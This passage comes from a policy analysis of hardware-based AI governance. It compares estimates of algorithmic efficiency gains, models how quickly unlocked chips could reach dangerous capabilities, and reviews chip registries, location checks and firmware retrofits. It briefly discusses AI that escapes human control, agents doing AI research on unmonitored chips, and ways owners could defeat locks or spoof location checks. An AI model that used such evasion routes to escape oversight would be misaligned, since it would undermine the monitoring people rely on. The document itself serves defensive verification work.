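The result is very sensitive to k. The gain is 4-fold using only Llama 2 and 20-fold using only Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1- to 50-fold. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives a 9-fold gain, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses a simpler method and reaches a much higher estimate. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher found the least training computation any model had needed to reach it so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to scores with better data was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so Scher treats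 none of them as exact. Scher's overall judgment is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found both slow and fast progress, depending on the measure. Improvements shared across the industry amounted to a 7.5-fold gain between the first part of that period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the smallest amount of computation with which any major developer reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in little more than two years, or about sixfold a year. When small developers were included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold over the same period, or roughly 60-fold a year.

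Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The article also updates the 2024 paper's interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Old methods run again at small scale | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Regression on 231 models, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
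| Mertens and colleagues | Regression on 809 models, shared progress only | 3.5-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability scores of 179 models | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgment | 10-fold | 2–50 |
| Scher | Least computation to reach each score | 16- or 57-fold | 2–200 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from the researchers measuring different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how much less computation it takes to match a capability that already exists. The 2024 and 2025 papers by Ho and colleagues measured something closer to how much AI would improve with better methods if computation stayed the same. Catch-up is probably faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs.

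Distillation can save a great deal of computation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training computation. The 3% figure doesn't count the computation used to train BERT itself. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded distilled models where they could identify them. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones.

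The newer estimates also include some progress in post-training, the stages after pre-training. Reasoning models, for example, score higher because they write long chains of thought before they answer. This makes training look more efficient but moves some of the computation to inference, so an owner with few chips would need to do that extra computation every time the model ran. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks that researchers use to compare them.

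Scher's method is also vulnerable to errors in the data. It picks out the models with the lowest estimated computation, so an estimate that is too low looks like progress. The method also overstates progress if the first model to reach a score used more computation than it needed. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the scores, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less computation, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this, and predicted a gain of about 13-fold over the following year, compared with Scher's 20-fold.

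The regressions assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which the "secret sauce" results contradict. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

For an agreement on locks, the right figure depends on who owns the unlocked chips and what they can copy. An owner who can train on a stronger model's answers may progress at Scher's median rate. If the strongest models were secret, an outsider would have to rely on published methods, and a rate nearer 3-fold a year seems more likely. A gain of 60-fold a year seems unlikely to continue for long. Even 10-fold a year would multiply to a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho doubts that changes in model design alone could explain that much.

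### When a capability comes within reach

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes C FLOP with today's best methods. The owner of some unlocked hardware can do only a fraction r of this in a training run of acceptable length. Every year, better methods divide the requirement by a, and a share s of the hardware survives. After t years, the requirement is C / aᵗ and the hardware can do r × C × sᵗ. The capability comes within reach when the two are equal:

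r × (a × s)ᵗ = 1, so t = ln(1/r) / ln(a × s).

C cancels, so the waiting time depends only on the size of the shortfall, the pace of progress and the rate at which chips fail. The formula applies only if a × s is greater than 1. Otherwise the hardware wears out at least as fast as methods improve, and the owner never catches up.

The table gives the waiting time in years, assuming no chip failures in the first three columns of results and 10% of chips failing each year in the last.

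| Yearly efficiency gain | r = 10% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% | r = 1%, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Hardware failures make little difference unless algorithmic progress is slow. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency, far more than even the most pessimistic estimates.

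Removing hardware also delays a capability only until better algorithms make up for the lost computing power. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, halving the unlocked stock gives a delay of ln 2 / ln a years, which is about 7.6 months for 3-fold yearly improvement, 3.6 months for 10-fold and 2 months for 60-fold. Removing 90% of the stock gives a delay of 2.1 years at the 3-fold rate and one year at the 10-fold rate. That may still be very useful to governments that need time, but it is a one-time delay. To keep the capability out of reach permanently, they would have to keep removing hardware as fast as methods improved.

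The fraction r should count only the computation that one owner could put into a single run. For example, 700,000 volunteers with gaming cards could do about a twentieth of the computation used to train Grok 4, after allowing for the losses from working over the internet. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, such a network could match Grok 4 about 2.7 years after its release in July 2025, or in early 2028. At 10 times a year, it could do so in late 2026. The frontier will be ahead of Grok 4 by then, so the volunteers would still be behind it.

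Much smaller clusters would take longer to catch up. Sixteen H100s, the most that one proposed international agreement would leave unmonitored, can do about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, a ten-thousandth of what it took to train Grok 4. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year, they would catch up with Grok 4 after 8.4 years. This would take 4 years at 10-fold a year and 2.2 years at 60-fold. Barnett warns that if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computing power would probably stop being feasible.

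Better methods also weaken limits on monitored chips. Barnett points out that a cap on training computation has to come down as methods improve, or developers will be able to train dangerous models without exceeding it. If governments set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to keep some capability out of reach, they would have to cut it to 10²³ after about two years of 3-fold annual progress, or after one year of 10-fold progress.

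Better algorithms also let a fixed stock of chips run trained models more efficiently. Scher cites a separate price study that found the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, the study attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. If that rate applied to an unlocked data center, each year it could run about three times as many copies of an equally capable model as the year before.

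### How far time can replace chips

An owner with too few chips can also train for longer. If 1,000 H100s can train a model in 90 days, 250 can do the same computation in 360 days. A company in a competitive market might not want to wait that long, but a government with a secret project might.

There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing, because starting later allows the use of better methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked this out for a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Let g be the combined yearly growth rate, in natural logarithms, of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A run that starts at time S and ends at time T achieves an amount of effective computation proportional to

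e^(gS) × (T − S).

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is largest when the length of the run is

T − S = 1/g = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending).

With their 2022 estimates of 0.28, 0.54 and 1.03, the best length was about 6.5 months. Epoch AI later updated this using 3-fold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.71 years,

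or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. The update omits spending because a developer with a growing budget can add new chips during a run and so has no need to wait for the money.

The owner of a fixed unlocked stock can't buy better chips or more of them, so only the software term remains and the best length for a training run is 1/ln a years. At 3-fold progress a year, this is about 11 months. Slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile, because there is less to gain by waiting. The table shows how run length affects the time to the end of training for an owner whose hardware can do 1% of the required computation in 90 days. Because these times include the run itself, the 90-day figures are about three months longer than those in the previous table.

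| Yearly efficiency gain | Best run length | Model finished after, with a 90-day run | Model finished after, with the best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 years | 11.6 years | 8.1 years |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 4.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |

A long training run can save the owner of a small stock of hardware several years when methods improve slowly, but very little time when they improve quickly, because the owner does nearly as well by waiting for better methods and then training for a few months. An agreement that slowed research would therefore keep small stocks harmless for longer, but by less than the simple waiting-time formula implies, because their owners could respond with longer runs.

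The bound relies on a simplified picture of how developers behave. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* challenges it with data on actual runs. A reply to that article concedes that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold while progress is fast. A secret government project would care less about market share, but it would still face hardware faults and software errors, and a run of two or three years would give an intelligence agency more time to find it.

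The calculation also assumes that the developer settles on a method at the start. If a developer could adopt most improvements partway through, for example by switching to better data, a long run would lose less by starting early.

### Whether small stocks get the full benefit

The waiting-time formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that better methods help everyone by the same factor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of the gains that Ho and colleagues measured in 2024. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most features mattered little. At small scale, all the improvements they could identify, including some from other studies, gave a combined gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. The 2024 paper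 implies a total of about 22,000-fold.

Two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run account for most of the difference. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, which process many tokens in parallel. In the tests, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as Transformers to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a large run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they got 352-fold. The other change was a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of text, known as Chinchilla scaling, which added 3.7-fold. All other improvements together contributed 2.6-fold:

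352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The paper's own unrounded total is 3,360. The two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into amounts that add.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than small ones. This is encouraging for a lock agreement, but only somewhat, because the developers they call small use very little computing power. Their low-end figure applies to runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can do in a few seconds. Four H100s could match the 2023-scale run in about 90 days, so nearly every owner of unlocked hardware who might worry a rival state can already get the full benefit of Transformers and Chinchilla scaling.

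More importantly, a fixed stock might improve more slowly in future than past estimates suggest. Some of the measured gains came from running the same methods at ever larger scale, where their advantage over older methods was greater, and the owner of a fixed stock can't keep scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. As training runs grow, these models appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. If algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, a stock with 1% of the required computation would need more than 11 years to catch up.

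The evidence for this is fairly thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated the results over several orders of magnitude. They warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They also didn't test improvements in data, or progress since 2023 in reinforcement learning, which may depend on scale differently.

Better data could favour small developers. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from carefully selected text because their capacity is limited, while large models can learn from almost any text. Mertens and colleagues found that more computation explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that better methods matter most below the frontier. The 50-fold reduction among major developers lowered the requirement from about 10²³ FLOP to less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 90 days.

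These findings are compatible if much of the saving below the frontier comes from better data and from copying larger models, neither of which Gundlach and colleagues tested. In that case, what a small stock of chips can do would grow quickly while stronger models were available to learn from, and much more slowly otherwise. A gain of 1.5-fold a year would then be too low an estimate for planning an agreement under which companies still sell access to powerful models. It would be more reasonable if the best models stayed secret and their developers stopped publishing.

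### Who finds improvements under a lock

The owners of unlocked chips don't have to discover better methods themselves. If developers with locked chips continue their research and publish it, anyone can use the results on unlocked hardware. A lock that only verifies or caps large training runs would leave most small experiments unaffected, so research on locked chips could keep making unlocked hardware more useful even if the lock kept the amount of that hardware fixed.

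Some improvements don't spread to other developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much from their computation as small developers do, and they attribute the difference to private methods and data. Criminals and small companies would lack much of this advantage, but the leading state could obtain it from its own companies. Its rival should therefore assume that the leading state would get more from each unlocked chip than public research suggests.

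Stricter locks could slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues add that methods that would work well at large scale may look useless in small tests. Researchers who could run only small experiments would have trouble finding such methods.

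*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on computing power also produces better algorithms, so algorithms improve more slowly when computing power grows more slowly. If that is right, an agreement that froze the locked fleet would also slow the gains that unlocked hardware gets from better algorithms. A 3-fold yearly gain estimated from a period of rapid growth would then be too high for the years after the freeze.

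Automated research could have the opposite effect. AI systems already do part of the work of finding better methods, and they could continue on a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli studied whether this could make progress accelerate with no growth in computing power or human staff. For progress to accelerate in Tadepalli's model, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, and each unit of computing power has to produce more research. The second condition is harder to meet. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and anything above 1 is enough. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations.

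That figure is probably too high for a world with strict locks, because Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers, not what they would need for experiments and training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include these possible bottlenecks and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They estimate that for it to do so, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also cites a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, which suggests that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results.

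Research could still become much faster without accelerating indefinitely. According to Globaia, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, though METR warned that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. If that meant efficiency doubled twice as often, a 3-fold yearly gain would become 9-fold. Someone with 1% of the required computation would then wait 2.1 years instead of 4.2 for it to be enough.

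Unlocked chips could run AI agents that do some of this research. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress through inference alone. Older H200s totaling 10,000 H100e could run about 14,000 agents at once. Those agents would have to share the chips with their own experiments, so they would probably find improvements more slowly than a frontier company with a million H100e. But they could continue after other developers stopped publishing, and rules restricting what human researchers may work on would not apply to them.

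## Whether a small unlocked share still matters

Researchers disagree about whether unlocked chips would still be dangerous if an agreement put working locks on 95% of the world's AI chips. Some take a relative view of the residual compute, the 5% left unlocked. They conclude that its owners would always be behind because they would have so much less computing power than the locked fleet. Others take an absolute view. They think some capabilities are dangerous no matter what anyone else has, so the danger depends only on when the unlocked chips can produce them.

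### The relative view

Better methods help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) divides the benefit into two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less every year, so more people can afford it. For example, training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance every year. The improvements that let a small developer match last year's best model therefore also let the largest developer build a better one.

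Suppose the locked fleet can do 19 units of useful training a year and the unlocked chips can do 1. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, then after about 2.7 years the locked fleet can do 361 units a year and the unlocked chips can do 19. The owner of the unlocked chips can then do what the locked fleet could do at the start, but the locked fleet is still 19 times ahead. Adding new locked chips would increase that lead.

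Aarne and Petrie cite this work when they argue that an agreement needs to govern only the advancing frontier. The leaders would usually discover a dangerous capability first and have some time to prepare for its spread. For example, a company with the best model could find and fix software weaknesses before anyone used a weaker model to exploit them. Extra chips would help even if the leader's model were no better, because the leader could run more copies of it.

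There is good evidence that leaders stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders have also become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4.

The evidence that a lead makes defence possible is much weaker. Pilz and colleagues offer a conceptual model but don't test it. They also warn that companies may not build defences unless governments pay for them, and that some defences would need access to sensitive networks or private messages. The leader's advantage is smallest against a well-resourced state, which can train models close to the frontier.

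### The absolute view

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal for a halt, says that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". For the same reason, Barnett, who co-wrote the proposal, objects to relying on a nearly complete census.

This view is most convincing for harms that a better model can't prevent. Pilz and colleagues accept that such harms may exist, and suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Defence can also come too late. In its proposal, MIRI accepts that securing all critical computer systems may eventually be possible, but it expects a period when AI can attack them and has not yet finished securing them.

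An AI system that escaped human control could be dangerous without being the most capable in the world. If the most capable models were also hard to control, nobody could rely on them for defence. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, even if the model itself is harmless. On that definition, the owner of a small stock of unlocked chips could build a catastrophically dangerous model at a lower level of capability.

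Some risky tools may need very little computing power. According to Pilz and colleagues, training AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in three days. They think similar tools could play a part in developing a weapon, though AlphaFold itself is not one.

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous general-purpose model. MIRI acknowledges this in its proposal and sets its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as a precaution. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025, and none has caused a disaster of the kind the proposal is meant to prevent. A fixed danger level may exist, as the absolute view holds, but that view may be wrong about where it is by several orders of magnitude.

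The two sides disagree less than it seems. Pilz and colleagues accept that during a long pause, the access effect would gradually let more people build dangerous models. Aarne and Petrie concede in an appendix that old chips without locks will inevitably undermine a fixed limit on computation. The relative view therefore depends on the leaders continuing to advance, which some locks would prevent.

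### What the locked chips are allowed to do

Chip designers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If 19 million of these had working locks and a single owner controlled the other million, that owner's position would depend on the rules for the locked chips, as the table shows.

| What the locks allow | Most computation the locked chips can put into one model in 90 days | Position of the owner of the unlocked million |
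|---|---|---|
| Training of any size, if verified | 5.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Can do a nineteenth as much |
| Training up to 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Can do three times as much |
| Running existing models only | None | The only one who can train, but can run far fewer copies |
| Nothing | None | Has all the computing power in use |

The relative view fits the first row. With equally good methods, the owner of the unlocked chips would be 2.7 years behind the locked fleet if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, or 1.3 years behind if it improved 10-fold. But this assumes that all the locked chips work on one model. In practice they would belong to many companies. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which would put it about six months ahead of someone with a million H100e at the 3-fold rate.

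But a cap on training can let the owner of a small unlocked share overtake developers who use locked chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that smaller developers catch up when leaders reach a performance ceiling. This happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s and so have little left to gain. A cap is an artificial ceiling that applies only to developers who use locked chips. In the second row, the owner of the unlocked million could reach the cap in 30 days and continue training beyond it.

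If the locked chips may only run existing models, their owners can still use them for defence and run many more copies than their opponent. But those models would no longer improve. The owner of the million unlocked chips could match the largest training runs of late 2026 in about five months, and then move ahead of everyone else.

In the last row, the unlocked chips have no working fleet to compete with. This could plausibly happen. MIRI's proposal would require owners to switch chips off whenever inspectors couldn't verify what they were doing, and Barnett treats this as a last resort if states stop trusting the monitoring. A foreign government that refused to sign licences would have the same effect. The owner of the unlocked 5% would then have the only available computing power, about as much as Meta's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025.

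### What a rival would have to believe

A rival of the United States would find little reassurance in the size of the locked American fleet. It should compare the American chips that remain unlocked with its own chips.

Five American companies held about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. Locking 95% of these would leave 700,000 unlocked. Chinese companies had just over a million H100e, or about 1.7 million if the central estimate of smuggling is right. On the higher estimate, the American companies had about eight times as much computing power. If the locked American chips stopped working, China would have more than twice as much as the United States, so locking only American chips would be a very large concession. If China also locked 95% of its chips, it would have only about 85,000 H100e unlocked, and the United States would again have about eight times as much. China would therefore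 have reason to ask for equal amounts of unlocked computing power, while the United States would probably prefer equal percentages.

A rival also needs to know what the unlocked chips could do before it could respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a test for a single data center, whose operator would have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Applied to a whole country, the test becomes

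unlocked chips × value of each chip × time to respond < computation needed for the violation.

Whether a small unlocked share matters depends heavily on what the agreement prohibits. The table uses the limits that *How to Catch a GPU* collects from several proposals. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the rival needs 90 days to discover a violation and respond, and that each chip performs like an ordinary H100.

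| Prohibited above | H100e that could reach the limit in 90 days | Share of 14 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 330,000 | 2.4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,300 | 0.024% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 330 | 0.0024% |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | 33 | 0.00024% |

Locking 95% of the chips would fail even the easiest of these tests, and locking 98% would pass it only if the rival believed the count. In its proposal, MIRI expects the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A cautious rival would add its highest estimate of the hidden stock to the declared number of unlocked chips.

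The unlocked chips also limit what a foreign key can achieve. Suppose the American chips run on one-week licences that China must help to sign. If the United States broke the agreement just after a renewal, it would have one more week of work from its 13.3 million locked chips. Its 700,000 unlocked chips could do the same amount of work in 19 weeks, and China could not stop them. Shortening the licences further would gain China little unless the United States also reduced its unlocked stock.

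### Whether breaking the agreement would pay

Even a capable remainder might not worry a rival that thought the leading state had no wish to use it. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two states that have joined an agreement. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let V be the value of winning, d the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking it as long as

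V × (1 − d) × w < 1.

If V is 1.5 and d is 10%, the agreement is stable while w is below 74%. If states value winning twice as much as keeping the agreement, w has to be below 56%. A high enough risk of catastrophe would deter a state that was certain to win. From the inequality, this happens when d exceeds 1 − 1/V, or one third if V is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/V, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

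Unlocked chips matter in this model because they increase w, by an amount that depends on the type of lock. If locks only verify what chips do, a state that discovers a violation can immediately respond with its whole fleet, and Aarne and Petrie expect w to stay fairly close to 50%. If locks enforce rules, the victim's chips may stay restricted while the violator's unlocked chips run without limits. Aarne and Petrie make this point about a state that has secretly found a way around its locks, but a secret stock of unlocked chips would have a similar effect. A small unlocked share is therefore most dangerous under the strictest locks, unless the victim can quickly release its own chips.

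The model is too simple to give a real probability of violation. It treats the two states as equals, but the United States has several times as many chips as China and would start with a higher w. The model is mainly useful for showing what the rival has to estimate: how much the unlocked share improves the leading state's chances, how much that state wants to win, and how much it fears a catastrophe.

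### Why the leading state's chips are worth more

An unlocked H100 is more useful to a state with leading AI companies than to a gamer or a small firm. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers can hire the best researchers, so they often find improvements first, and they increasingly keep them private. Such improvements now spread mainly when employees change jobs. A government that took over unlocked chips could probably also use its companies' staff, private methods and data.

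The companies' existing models may matter even more, because a state that has their weights can improve them without repeating the pre-training. MIRI's proposal deals with this by capping further training on models that existed before the agreement at a tenth of the limit for new ones.

Suppose, for example, that private methods make each chip three times as productive and that starting from existing weights cuts the remaining computation by a factor of ten. If the two advantages multiply, 700,000 unlocked H100e would do as much for the leading state as 21 million would for a newcomer. China has strong models of its own, so its disadvantage would be much smaller. But it would not know the size of that disadvantage, because the leading state's best methods and weights are secret.

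By the chip-hours test, a factor of 30 would reduce the unlocked stock that could be tolerated under a 10²⁷ FLOP limit from 330,000 H100e to 11,000. The lower figure is less than 0.1% of the American stock and close to the size at which outsiders can no longer be sure of finding a secret site.

### How the offer weakens with time

Locks on 95% of existing chips would reassure a rival most on the day they took effect. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell 3-fold each year, then after 2.7 years the United States could use its unlocked chips alone to train any model it could have trained when it made the offer. It could do this even if China withheld its signature and every locked American chip stopped. A fall in the unlocked share from 5% to 1% over that time would matter little if it came from growth in the locked fleet.

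To keep the capability of its unlocked chips constant, the United States would have to remove two-thirds of them every year:

| Time since the locks began | Unlocked H100e allowed | Share of the original 14 million locked or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 700,000 | 95% |
| 1 year | 233,000 | 98.3% |
| 2 years | 78,000 | 99.4% |
| 3 years | 26,000 | 99.8% |

At 10-fold yearly progress, the allowance would fall to 70,000 after one year and 7,000 after two. MIRI's proposal applies the same reasoning to its limit on unmonitored clusters. At the 3-fold rate, inspectors who began by monitoring clusters larger than 16 H100s would, after two years, have to monitor clusters as small as two H100s to have the same assurance.

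Progress also comes in jumps. The proposal cites an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed for language models 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An agreement with only yearly reviews of its coverage could fall well behind after a discovery like that, and the rival might not learn of the discovery if the leading state kept it secret. This is one reason MIRI's proposal would also restrict research. If those restrictions worked, the allowance in the table could fall more slowly.

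### What partial coverage can still achieve

Locks that left 5% of the chips free would still cause a delay, since the unlocked chips would need 2.7 years to catch up with the original fleet at 3-fold yearly progress, or 1.3 years at 10-fold. By comparison, MIRI's proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Pilz and colleagues suggest using such a period for measures that don't rely on having a better model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment.

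Partial coverage can also give a state more to lose by breaking a promise. If China held one of the keys, a secret American project on 700,000 unlocked chips would put the other 13.3 million at risk, and with them much of the American AI industry. Aarne and Petrie see such mutual vetoes mainly as leverage for a state that has fallen behind to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology. The threat would deter a project that needed years and was likely to leak, but it would do much less to stop one that could produce a decisive advantage before anyone discovered it.

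Ansari similarly argues that locks needn't be tamper-proof if evading them costs companies and criminals more than complying, and if a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The first standard applies fairly well to unlocked chips, since a company that had to buy old hardware and run it in secret would usually do better to get a licence. The second applies poorly, because a state can use a chip that never had a lock without leaving any sign of tampering.

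Modest rules don't require locks on as many chips. Barnett says that a system based mainly on legal liability or companies' safety reports may not need comprehensive monitoring. Aarne and Petrie describe another rule that can work when some chips are unlocked, which requires every publicly available model to match a training run that the locks have verified. A company could still train a prohibited model on unlocked chips, but it couldn't sell the model without revealing what it had done. Few companies would spend billions of dollars training a model under that restriction, though a military might.

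The same distinction applies to the larger promises that Aarne and Petrie discuss. A leading state could promise to preserve the balance of power by limiting its lead in AI. An unlocked share much smaller than the rival's fleet would not greatly upset that balance, at least at first. A promise never to develop technology that could defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent is much harder to support with partial locks, because a single success on the unlocked chips would break it.

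## Ways to reduce or monitor unlocked hardware

A leading state that wants a rival to believe its promises can get rid of unlocked chips, fit them with controls, or let the rival monitor their use. Nearly all of these measures require someone to find the chips first.

### Counting and registering chips

Chips with a paper trail are the easiest to find. MIRI's proposal for a halt would require owners to declare their chips. Governments would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Even secret government projects probably bought their chips through ordinary channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check a sample of the records, which would expose fewer commercial secrets than handing over all of them. Customs records use vague product codes but can still help trace chips that crossed a border.

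In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments. Tracking should also be fairly cheap, because a few companies sell nearly all AI accelerators. But a sales record identifies the first buyer, and a chip can change hands many times afterwards.

A registry would keep the count up to date. MIRI's proposal would give each country 120 days to list the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster above a size limit, and require a new list every 90 days. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before any chips were moved. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state could not remove chips from its list as broken and repair them later.

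Inspectors could verify a chip registry with existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how they would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none are removed. The main drawback is that each side would have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centers.

Location checks over the internet would need less access. A chip replies to signals from servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. A reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 km away, because light can travel only 300 km, there and back, in that time. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because an owner who extracted it could have a different computer answer from the expected place.

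These checks are the toughest option in the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America. The bill would also allow periodic audits, but Rehman argues that these need to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move the chips before auditors arrive.

### Retrofit and recall

Once a government knows where unlocked chips are, it can try to add locks to them. Technicians could do this inside the data centers of the five companies that own most of the chips. Smaller owners would probably have to send their chips in, as in a product recall.

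The cheapest retrofit is a firmware update. An H100 already counts its operations and data transfers, so new firmware could in principle make it stop at a licensed limit. Ansari considers this the weakest kind of meter against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. Owners can also decline the update. MIRI suggests combining it with essential security patches, which might persuade individuals and companies to install it but would not bind a state.

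The alternative is to attach a device outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two kinds. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so a verifier can compare it with the work the owner declared. An analog sensor measures a physical quantity such as power use to show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Technicians could add some versions to chips whose own security nobody trusts, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

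A plug-in device needs a seal that reveals tampering, a design that both states have inspected, and a position where all the relevant traffic has to pass through it. That position is hard to find for H100s, because the eight chips in a server exchange data over their own links, which a device on the network cable would miss. The seal would therefore probably have to go around the whole server.

Some hardware can't be retrofitted. Petrie's licence-checking circuits are part of the silicon, so nobody can add them to a finished chip. A firmware lock gives little protection on a chip that accepts unsigned firmware or has no protected key, and owners might have to replace such chips. Technicians also can't visit every home that has a gaming card, or fit devices to chips they haven't found.

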